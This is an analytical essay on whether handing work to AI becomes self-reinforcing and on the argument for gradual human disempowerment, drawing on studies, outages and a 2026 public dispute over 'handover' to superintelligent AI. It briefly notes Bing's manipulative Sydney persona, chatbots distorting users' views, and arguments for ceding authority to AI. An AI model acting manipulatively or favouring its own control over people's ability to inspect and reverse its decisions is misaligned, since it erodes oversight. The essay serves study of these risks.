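Short experiments can't show a lasting loss of skill because a drop in performance within an hour may come from tiredness, annoyance or lack of practice. Such experiments also usually start with people who don't yet have the skill. Fan proposes linking students' chatbot records, with their consent, to tests they take without AI, immediately and after a delay. The tests would include unfamiliar problems, and researchers would randomly vary whether the AI gave answers, hints or feedback. Realistic effects are probably small, so Fan expects such a study to need thousands of students.

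To test for skill loss, researchers would need to run a similar experiment on people who are already good at their jobs. Suppose a large accounting firm tests its staff without AI, and they score 80 out of 100 on average. It then randomly assigns half of them to keep doing some reconciliations by hand, while the others give them all to a model. A year later, the first group scores 76 and the second 70. Since both groups declined, only the 6-point difference between them is the effect of handing over all the reconciliations.

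The firm could then give everyone two weeks of practice. If both groups returned to 80, the staff would only have been rusty. If the second group stayed behind, the loss would be more serious. The firm should also plant errors in some of the model's reconciliations and see who finds them. Accountants who had become slow at the work but still caught the errors would have lost a skill but kept control over the result.

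The hardest part may be getting people to work without AI. In two of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, between a quarter and about a third of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, even though they had to do without it for only about an hour.

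## Whether delegation makes further delegation more likely and harder to reverse

Delegation reinforces itself only if handing work to a model makes people more likely to hand over more, or makes it harder to go back to having people do the work. Programmers who use AI in an experiment that forbids it may just find it convenient, so their behavior alone doesn't show either effect.

New products often spread slowly, then quickly, and level off once most people who want them have them. Self-reinforcing delegation can produce the same rising curve, so fast growth alone doesn't show that delegation makes further delegation more likely. The two should differ when AI becomes worse or more expensive. If adoption is ordinary, people who started using AI when its price fell to a certain level should stop when the price rises above that level again, whereas many of them should carry on if delegation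 is self-reinforcing.

### The cost of going back

Suppose an accounting firm pays its staff $100 a year per client to reconcile the client's accounts, and a model can do the same work for $60. The firm switches and dismisses the team. Going back would require recruiting and training a new team, which would add $30 a year per client. The firm was willing to switch once AI cost less than $100, but it would return to human staff only if AI cost more than $130.

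Between those prices, the firm's choice depends on its history, which economists call hysteresis. At $115, a firm that had kept its team would use people, but one that had dismissed its team would stay with AI, even though it would be paying $15 more than its staff used to cost. At $60 both firms would choose AI, so a firm that keeps using AI while it is cheap isn't necessarily trapped.

The cost of rebuilding can also rise as experienced staff leave. If the firm keeps two of its ten accountants to check the model's work, they could train new staff, and rebuilding might add only $10. If it waits until everyone who knew the work has retired, rebuilding might add $60, and the firm would return only at $160. Delegation then reinforces itself, because stopping becomes more expensive each year.

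Researchers have proposed several loops through which delegation could reinforce itself. In each, delegation changes something, and that change leads to more delegation or makes delegation harder to reverse. Here, a loop counts as observed if evidence from everyday use supports both steps, partly observed if it supports one, and conjectured if there is little such evidence for either. None of the five main proposals yet has good evidence for both steps.

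### Competitive pressure

Kulveit and colleagues name four pressures on firms to adopt AI. Firms that let AI make decisions may outcompete those that insist on close human oversight. AI systems are easy to copy, while human experts take years to train. Minimum wages and social security contributions apply to human workers but not to AI. Firms and workers may also stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. Easy copying and lighter regulation don't grow stronger as AI is used more, so they aren't feedback loops. Competition could be one, if each firm that automates gives its rivals more reason to follow.

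Some firms are increasing their use of language models much faster than others. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the 10% of business customers that use the most output tokens per active user with typical firms, defined as the middle 10%. The heavy users generated 2.6 times as many tokens per active user as typical firms in January 2026, and 8.3 times as many by June. The gap was widest in information and technology, at 11.7 times, and narrowest in manufacturing, at 5.3 times.

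A widening gap is weak evidence of competitive pressure, since firms under pressure to follow the leaders ought to be catching up. OpenAI also ranks the firms again every month, so June's leaders may not be January's. If a different firm each month had agents rewrite its old software, the data would always show a wide gap even though no firm stayed ahead. The data don't cover sales or profits, and heavy use may not yet give firms much of an advantage. Demirer and colleagues found that AI increased the number of software releases far less than the amount of code.

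Workers may feel the pressure before their employers do. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026), ten frequent users in South Korea went without language models for four working days. Participants said they needed AI to stay competitive, and one said his professor had told him to use it to get paperwork over with. Ten people can't show how common this is, but they describe the second step of the loop, in which other people's use puts those who abstain at a disadvantage.

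Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, offer a theory of why competition could lead to too much automation. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but the worker spends less, and all firms in the market share the lost sales. Suppose again that a job costs $100 with a person and $60 with AI. Workers spend half their income in the market, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the wages they lose. Each replaced job then reduces the market's sales by 0.5 × 0.7 × $100, or $35. With ten firms, the one that automates loses only $3.50 of those sales. It gains $36.50, while the ten together gain just $5, before the cost of fitting AI into their work. Each firm therefore automates more than would be best for the firms and their owners as a group.

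This model's main result isn't backed by measurements, and the model doesn't describe a loop in which delegation leads to more delegation. In its basic version, a firm's best choice is the same whatever its rivals do, so one firm's automation doesn't make another's more likely. Competitive pressure has been partly observed, since some workers report it and some firms delegate far more than others, but there is hardly any evidence that the firms that delegate most force others to follow.

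### Falling investment in people

If firms expect AI to do a job soon, they have less reason to train people for it, and people have less reason to learn it. Fewer people can then do the work, which makes AI more necessary. Kulveit and colleagues call this "anticipatory disinvestment", and it could begin before AI is good enough to do the job.

In Anthropic's (2026) survey of Claude users, close to six in ten expected AI to be able to do a larger share of their tasks within a year. Compared with workers at later career stages, early-career workers said AI could do more of their work and were more worried about losing their jobs. Employers are also hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI, though how much of that is due to AI is unknown.

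The second step would take years to appear. Suppose a firm has 20 senior accountants, two of whom retire each year, and starts two new people a year on five years of training to replace them. If the firm stops taking trainees in 2026, it notices no shortage until 2031, because earlier trainees are still qualifying. If it starts again in 2033, the first of the new trainees qualify in 2038. By then 14 of the 20 senior posts are empty. The firm could hire from competitors, but only if they had kept training people.

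Shortages also tend to correct themselves, since higher pay for experienced accountants would attract trainees. Not everyone responds to AI by giving up on their skills, since the heaviest delegators in Anthropic's survey tended to think their skills were gaining value. Only part of this loop has been observed. Hiring has fallen, but no resulting shortage of experienced people has appeared yet.

### Users who improve with practice

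People who use AI may become more skilled with it, get better results and so use it more. In its March 2026 report, Anthropic compared people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier with newer users. The earlier users' conversations were about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same tasks, and 4 when it also adjusted for differences in model, country and type of use.

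These adjustments don't rule out that less successful users had left. Suppose 100 people sign up. Half succeed 70% of the time and half 60%, so the average is 65%. If 40 of the less successful group give up, the average among those who remain rises to about 68%, although nobody has improved. Early users may also have been more technically skilled from the start. Anthropic would have to follow the same people over time, including those who quit, to separate learning from these effects.

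Experience with Claude is associated with better results, but the evidence on whether it leads to more delegation is mixed. Longer-standing users were more likely than newer ones to work through a task with Claude and much less likely to hand over the whole task. Anthropic had earlier expected experienced users to automate more, and acknowledges that this finding points the other way. However, experienced users of Claude Code let it act without approval more often than new users do.

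### Fewer public answers

When a programmer asks a question on Stack Overflow, a public question-and-answer site, the reply can help everyone who has the same problem later. If she asks a chatbot, only she sees the answer. The economists Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) argue that this could erode the knowledge people share. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, reduce the argument to a simple equation:

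next year's stock = (1 − δ) × this year's stock + λ × effort

Here δ is the share of public knowledge that goes out of date each year, and λ is how much each unit of people's effort adds. Suppose a tenth goes out of date each year and people add just enough to replace it. If they halve their effort, the stock of knowledge will eventually halve too, but about 80% of it will remain after five years. The decline can also speed up, because people gain less from working on a problem when they have less shared knowledge to build on, so they may contribute even less. In the economists' model, public knowledge collapses only if people cut their effort sharply as AI improves. Kallel and El Louadi point out that the economists did not estimate how sharply people do so.

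Public answers have become scarcer. Kallel and El Louadi cite del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024), who found that the number of questions on Stack Overflow fell by about a quarter in the six months after ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no comparable decline on Reddit, so people didn't just lose interest in online communities.

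Han and colleagues examined which Stack Overflow questions disappeared. They used a model to classify 54,600 Python questions by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about a third of the total before ChatGPT to about 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. Common topics, on which models have plenty of training data, lost share to rare ones. They conclude that AI mainly erodes easy, common knowledge and that harder knowledge persists.

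These figures are shares, so the number of hard questions could have fallen too. If the site once received 1,000 questions a week and now receives 250, a rise from 15% to 54% would mean that advanced questions fell from 150 to 135. The loss of easy questions may matter less than it seems, since many probably already had an answer on the site. Some discussion may also have moved to private chats and company wikis. That would preserve the knowledge but keep it from the public, though AI companies might still be able to train on some of the chats.

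This loop may not increase delegation. Models learn from public answers, and if a shortage of those answers made models worse, people would probably delegate less. Delegation would reinforce itself only if the human alternative declined faster than the models did. For example, a programmer who gave up on her chatbot might find no recent answers on Stack Overflow and go back to the chatbot. The decline in public questions is well documented, but its effect on later delegation is not.

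### Models trained on people who use models

Language models learn from what people write and do, and people increasingly write and act with models' help. Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno warn that future models will therefore learn from behaviour that earlier models have shaped. They distinguish this from model collapse, in which models that train on AI-generated text gradually lose the rarer kinds of content. A company can reduce the risk of model collapse by filtering out AI text, but it can't filter out a chatbot's influence on the opinions of people who write every word themselves.

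Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno cite three sets of experiments from 2024, by Doshi and Hauser, Padmakumar and He, and Anderson and colleagues. The experiments found that AI can improve one person's work while making different people's work more alike. Suppose ten writers each write their own ending to a story, and readers rate the endings 5 out of 10 on average. With a chatbot's help, each writes an ending rated 7, but eight use the same twist, so someone who reads all ten finds fewer different ideas.

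Early signs of influence have appeared outside the laboratory. Words that models favour have become more common in speech on podcasts. Kulveit and colleagues also describe a chatbot's behaviour returning through training data. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile, manipulative persona called Sydney. Posts and news stories about Sydney became part of the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now make unrelated models behave in the same way. This did not require people to change their own behaviour, however, because the data were about a chatbot.

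Ferraz de Arruda and Moreno acknowledge that no one has studied the full loop. It could be weak if people use different models, ask different questions or distrust the advice. More uniform ideas don't by themselves lead to more delegation, but they might if people came to prefer the kind of advice that models give. Users already tend to approve of replies that could distort their views. The loop is still a conjecture, since a change in vocabulary is little evidence of how people make decisions.

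### What happens when AI is unavailable

Bans, outages and experiments give more direct evidence of how hard it is to return to unaided work. Italy suddenly banned ChatGPT in spring 2023. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used data on more than 36,000 GitHub users to compare the daily output of programmers in Italy with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. After the ban, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. Programmers therefore managed without ChatGPT, but it had been available for only about four months.

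Three years later, going without AI seems harder. During four days without it, Oh and colleagues' participants put off tasks, gave up on some and underestimated how long the rest would take. A junior developer said he was unable to catch a bug, and one student said she would not have joined the study if she had had a coding assignment due. But some participants found asking other people more helpful than asking a model, and several felt that the work was more their own. The researchers had chosen people who depended heavily on AI, and six of the ten were students, so the results don't apply to workers in general. The study was also too short to show whether people would have adapted.

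Some programmers now refuse to work without AI even for pay. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, tried to repeat an earlier experiment in which developers submitted tasks and a random draw decided whether they could use AI for each one. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks for the same reason. One developer completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI.

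The refusals are good evidence that developers prefer working with AI, but weaker evidence that they depend on it. One developer compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber, but someone who dislikes working without AI may still be able to do it. Preferences can also be a poor guide to productivity. In METR's earlier experiment, with tools from early 2025, developers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI. METR thinks AI probably speeds them up now, but the refusals make the size of the gain hard to measure.

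Outages have become more frequent, though they are usually short. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that Ookla, a company that monitors internet services, analysed complaints about ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Ookla counted the days on which a service received more than ten times its median number of complaints. There were 6 such days in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, 39 of them Claude's. The count probably overstates how much less reliable Claude became, because Ookla used one median for the whole period. A service that gains users quickly will pass the threshold more easily later on, even if its faults are no worse.

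The number of complaints also doesn't show how much work people lost. NDTV reported that during a Claude outage in early 2026, a startup founder wrote that productivity in Silicon Valley had dropped by 90%. He was joking, but he added that he hadn't typed a line of code in two months. A firm could measure an outage's effect by comparing how many tasks its teams finished that week with the week before. Comparing whole weeks would account for any work people caught up on after the service returned.

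### Switching to another provider

A firm can depend on language models without depending on any one provider. In the accounting example, suppose moving to a rival's model would add $5 a year per client. The firm's current provider can then charge at most $5 more than the rival, even though going back to human workers would cost much more. Competition between providers keeps the price down but doesn't make human work easier to restore.

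Individuals can switch chatbots easily. One participant in Oh and colleagues' study preferred to switch from ChatGPT to xAI's Grok rather than ask another person. Switching is probably harder for firms whose agents rely on plugins to connect to company data and tools. At the firms that use OpenAI's products most heavily, 21% of weekly users use plugins, compared with 9% at typical firms.

Customers sometimes lose access to a model without warning. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to disable both models for every customer in order to comply. Its other models remained available. The two models had been out for only three days (Stan, *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and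 Mythos 5*, 2026), so few customers can have come to depend on them. The same order a year after launch would have been a better test of how easily firms can switch.

A few companies provide the most widely used models, and their services can fail at the same time. On 3 September 2026 ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages (Schoon, 2026, *It's not just you; ChatGPT, Claude, and Grok are all down*). The Slovenian publication Monitor, in *Trenutek, ko so obstali ChatGPT, Claude, Grok in Gemini* (2026), reported that Google's Gemini was affected too. By its account, Claude had problems for just under three hours and ChatGPT and Grok for about two, and the three overlapped for roughly an hour. Monitor found it surprising that the world did not stop. Tiwari's *Global AI Blackout* (2026) reports that Americans submitted more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT.

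A second provider is little help if it relies on the same infrastructure as the first. In November 2025 a fault at Cloudflare, a company that carries traffic for many websites, took down ChatGPT and other services. A firm can protect itself by running a model on its own computers or keeping people who can do the most urgent work by hand.

### What pushes back

Rising prices can slow delegation or reverse it. Orosz (2026) reports in *The Pulse* that GitHub announced large price increases for its Copilot coding assistant in April 2026. Errors also limit what people hand over. Appel and colleagues found that Claude succeeds less often on tasks that would take a person longer. Newer models can manage longer tasks, however, so this limit keeps rising.

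Liability for a model's errors can be expensive enough to deter a firm from switching to AI, but not enough to make it switch back. Suppose the accounting firm's model makes mistakes that lead to one $2,000 claim a year for every 40 clients, or $50 per client. This raises the cost of AI from $60 to $110 per client. If the firm had known this beforehand, it would have kept its staff at $100. Now that it has dismissed them, it will stay with AI, because going back would cost $130.

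Customers who want to reach a person can also resist delegation, though Klarna met that demand while keeping its chatbot. Commonwealth Bank of Australia could reverse its job cuts cheaply because it did not have to recruit or train a new team.

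## Whether the evidence fits the argument for gradual disempowerment

Delegation could cost people influence over society even if it doesn't reinforce itself. Kulveit and colleagues rest their argument for gradual disempowerment on six claims:

1. Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people's interests.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people's work and thought.
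3. If AI takes over that work and thought, the systems will serve people less well.
4. AI will win important roles in competition with people, and may pursue the goals it is given more ruthlessly than people would.
5. If one system stops serving people, the others become more likely to do the same.
6. People could therefore lose their influence gradually and perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

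The central claim is that institutions serve people partly because they need them. A government that treats its population badly risks strikes, lower tax revenue, and officials or soldiers who refuse orders. If AI did the work and carried out the orders, those risks would be much smaller. This could happen without anyone seizing power or the AI rebelling. The peer-reviewed version, *Position* (2025), is a position paper and doesn't report an experiment.

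### Richer, but with less influence

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people's share of influence shrinks, though they may live better than before. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure what they need.

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and workers receive 60 of them. AI doubles output to 200, but the workers' share falls to 40%. They now receive 80 units, so they are a third richer, but they control a smaller part of the economy. If their share then falls to 20%, they receive 40 units and are worse off than at the start.

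The distinction also applies to culture and the state. People might enjoy more films and books than ever while AI shapes most of what gets made, or receive excellent public services from a government that no longer responds to their votes. Their disempowerment would be absolute if ideas that harmed them spread through the culture, or if the state stopped protecting them.

### Objections to the six claims

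An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, questions whether society was organised around human flourishing even before AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, replies that populations have grown, become richer and lived longer despite wars and pollution. Long-run figures on health and income are therefore the best evidence for the first claim. A long decline in them while institutions still depended on human work would have counted against it.

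A stronger objection is that owners and voters can direct AI without doing any work. Tom Davidson argues in *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and that if the systems do earn wages, people can tax them. Jedlička (2026) similarly argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that the argument for gradual disempowerment underestimates the capacity of voters and organised groups to resist.

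In reply, Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's argument that owning capital may not preserve power. English aristocrats owned most of the land before the Industrial Revolution, yet much of the new wealth and influence went to other people. The same could happen to owners who leave every investment decision to AI.

Countries that rely on oil revenue offer a rough test of the central claim, because their governments depend less on their citizens' work. Many are not democracies, which fits the claim. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so good institutions can survive when a government needs its people's labour less. If governments raised most of their revenue from AI and still responded to voters, that would count against the claim.

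Past automation usually left people better off, which is a reason to doubt that AI will make institutions serve them less. Kulveit and colleagues raise this objection and reply that earlier machines took over particular kinds of work, so people could move to others, especially work that required thinking. AI, they add, may eventually do that work too. Low unemployment so far fits the historical pattern, although employers are hiring fewer young people for jobs exposed to AI. Kulveit and colleagues' reply would gain support if AI repeatedly took over new kinds of work before displaced people could train for them.

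Davidson also doubts that competition would push leaders into giving up control. If AI is aligned, meaning it reliably does what people want, leaders could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power. Only a few countries and companies lead in AI, so he thinks they could agree to stop.

Davidson himself gives the best reply when he makes the strongest case he can for the opposing view. People might prefer AI that played down the danger, and companies would then sell it to them. This is plausible for consumers, since Claude users approved of conversations that could distort their views. It is less plausible for a head of state, who has other advisers and more to lose. A good test would be whether leaders who received such a warning acted on it when a rival did not.

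Jedlička mainly objects to the claim that a failure in one system spreads to others. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues count only feedback that makes the problem worse, and so describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the links between systems work in both directions. A government can regulate companies, but rich companies can also influence the government and the culture.

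In a Reuters/Ipsos survey, 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*), though many may object only to the noise or the effect on electricity bills. Jedlička's argument would gain support if public opposition led to laws that limited the replacement of people, while Kulveit and colleagues' would gain support if AI companies regularly got the laws they wanted against voters' wishes.

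Davidson disputes the final claim, arguing that power may pass to a few people rather than to machines. He accepts that states may neglect citizens whose labour they no longer need, but sees little reason why the people who own and control the AI would lose power too. In notes he calls "very rough", he guesses that everyone being disempowered despite aligned AI is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

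Most people would lose influence whether a small group controlled the AI or nobody did, but the remedy depends on which happens. Limits on individual owners would do more against a concentration of power than against a system that nobody controls. Davidson would be right if a small group could still change what the AI did after everyone else had lost that ability, while the case for Kulveit and colleagues would be stronger if even that group could not.

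He also expects a gradual problem to leave time to respond, but that depends on people noticing it. As 80,000 Hours points out, the first companies and politicians to rely on AI would succeed, so they would have little reason to stop.

### Inspect, redirect, take back

People can lose agency without any clear, dramatic moment, according to RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026), an interview with a policy researcher who has modelled how this could happen. Three tests help to distinguish losing influence from handing over a task: whether people can inspect the work, redirect it and take it back.

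Anthropic is a good example of a firm that has delegated a great deal of work. By September 2026 Claude had written over 90% of the company's code, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Staff can inspect any part of the code, but probably not all of it, given how much their agents produce. They can redirect the work, and agents in their sessions spend most of the time waiting for them to do so. Taking the work back would be hardest, because although engineers could presumably still write code by hand, the company would fall behind its competitors unless those competitors did the same. Anthropic therefore passes the test of redirection, but only partly passes the tests of inspection and taking work back.

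The cultural case is Sydney, the Bing chatbot's manipulative persona, which later models can imitate. Anyone can read the posts about Sydney, but it is much harder to inspect how they affect a model trained on them. Companies can redirect a model by training it not to behave that way, but nobody can take the posts back because they have been copied too widely. Still, the effect on human influence seems small, since the persona usually appears only if a user prompts for it. A failed test is more serious when the work affects many people's decisions.

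In government, staff on the Trump administration's cost-cutting team had ChatGPT sort humanities grants. They could read its short answers, change the question or ignore the result, so they kept their influence over the work. The scholars who lost their grants could do none of this, and the details became public only through a lawsuit. Influence passed from the scholars and the agency to a few officials, which is closer to Davidson's concern than to a loss of control to machines.

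A government can also take work away from one AI company without returning it to people. In February 2026 the Trump administration banned Anthropic from government contracts because the company would not allow its models to be used for domestic surveillance or for autonomous weapons beyond human control. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents* reports that other companies, notably OpenAI, quickly offered to do what Anthropic had refused. The government easily found another supplier, but that is little evidence of whether it could manage without any AI supplier.

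### Labour's share, consumer spending and legal duties

If economies come to need people less, labour's share of income should fall. In the United States it was 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. By another measure, workers' pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 may become the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of the country's income. The two measures are defined differently, so the gap between these figures doesn't show a fall from one quarter to the next.

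These record lows fit the argument, but they are weak evidence for it. Michael Barr of the US central bank said in November that the share had stayed between 60% and 65% after the Second World War and began to fall in 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). The decline therefore began more than 20 years before ChatGPT appeared. To link the recent part to AI, economists would have to show that the decline sped up after ChatGPT's release, and that it sped up most in the industries that use AI most. Even then, a smaller share of income would not prove that workers had less influence over the government.

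Consumer spending shows how far production still depends on what people want to buy. Kulveit and colleagues put it at about 70% of US output, using 2024 figures. That share could stay high while labour's share fell, because pensioners and shareholders also spend money. This would fit Davidson's view that people can keep directing the economy as owners. A long fall in both shares would be more worrying, since more of the economy would then be producing things for companies, governments or AI systems.

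Spending is a limited indicator because it doesn't show who made the choice. If a family lets an agent pick its groceries, insurance and holidays, its spending still counts as consumer demand, even though the agent's developer could have gained much of the family's influence over which products succeed.

There is no comparable figure for legal duties that keep a person accountable. Since 2018, the European Union's data protection law has given people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions made solely by automated means. A manager's token signature is not supposed to exempt a decision from this rule, but outsiders can rarely tell how carefully the manager reviewed it. In the United States, the two federal judges whose staff had used AI remained responsible for their rulings. Kulveit and colleagues propose further requirements for human oversight.

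Counting the laws that require a person's approval would show how many decisions need it, but not how often that person says no. Regulators could test how often officials reject wrong recommendations by mixing some deliberately wrong ones in with the real ones. If officials rejected hardly any, the law would still leave someone to blame but would no longer give people much control over the decisions.

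### When people with AI outcompete people without it

*Who's in Charge?*, by Sharma and colleagues, suggests how distorted conversations could contribute to people's loss of influence over society. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams get more done but their work reflects their members' values less faithfully, important work could drift away from what people want, even though a person still approves all of it.

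Suppose a council asks for comments on a plan to clear a forest. Ten residents who oppose the plan write one comment each by hand. Ten others, who oppose it just as strongly, send four each, written with a chatbot that softens their objections. Of the 50 comments the council receives, 40 are milder than their senders' real views. The council could reasonably conclude that most people would accept a compromise, though none of the 20 residents would.

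Separate studies provide some evidence for each part of this argument. AI helped support staff resolve more issues per hour, and in the experiment by Abdulhai and colleagues, people who relied heavily on a model wrote more neutral essays and were just as satisfied with them. But nobody has shown that the same teams both outcompete others and misrepresent their members' values. Severe potential for distortion was also rare in the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, and people may check work more carefully when their job depends on it.

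Researchers could test the argument by asking people for their views before they write and randomly assigning some of them to write with a language model. They would compare how much each group wrote and how well independent readers could identify the writers' original views. The argument would be much weaker if those using a model wrote more and expressed their views just as accurately.

Sharma and colleagues add that small distortions can accumulate. Someone who takes a job because of a misleading conversation will face her next decision in circumstances she might not have chosen. Gradual disempowerment would go further, leaving people with fewer ways to influence the economy or the state, however clearly they understood their own values.

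### The November 2026 dispute

In November 2026, AI leaders argued in public about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI, which would be far more capable than any person. Mills (2026) reported in the Axios article *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, hand over authority to such systems. They reasoned that if AI could prevent disasters or cure diseases better than any person, refusing its decisions would become irrational or even unethical. The report relied on unnamed sources.

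Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." On 30 November he and Greg Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that AI should "maximize human empowerment".

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. He wrote that neither efficiency nor security could justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, reports that Amodei accused rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning" because they repeated slogans about human control without making their products any different. Axios stood by its original report.

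The two sides' stated positions are close. Altman called a gradual handover of society's future "a terrible idea", and Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* that Amodei used the same words about handing governance to AI. But in February Amodei had said that where lives or safety are at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. He has also said that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

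Amodei distinguishes between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. The distinction is useful, but a large enough collection of tasks can amount to governing. If AI assessed every benefit claim, set every hospital's priorities and drafted every regulation, ministers might keep their authority but have little influence. How much influence they had would depend on whether they could inspect, redirect and take back the decisions. Amodei accepts that some tasks may need limits, including AI's work on building its successors.

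Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that Amodei's writing and more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders make it reasonable to infer support for a handover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds Amodei's denial consistent with his earlier public statements. Mowshowitz is more concerned that AI companies reject a handover without having a workable alternative. The only alternative he considers no worse than a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

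Davidson, by contrast, thinks refusing to hand control to aligned AI could be a grave mistake, because people are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent. This argument depends on knowing that the AI is aligned, and on people being able to correct the decision if it turns out to be wrong.

Others expect a handover whether or not it is desirable. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls this expectation a "silent consensus" and rejects it. He said, "It is consensus because people share the intuition that it is inevitable," according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). The dispute is about what people should do with future systems, so it isn't evidence that people have already lost influence. But if the people who build AI think a handover is inevitable, they have less reason to design systems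 that let others take control back.
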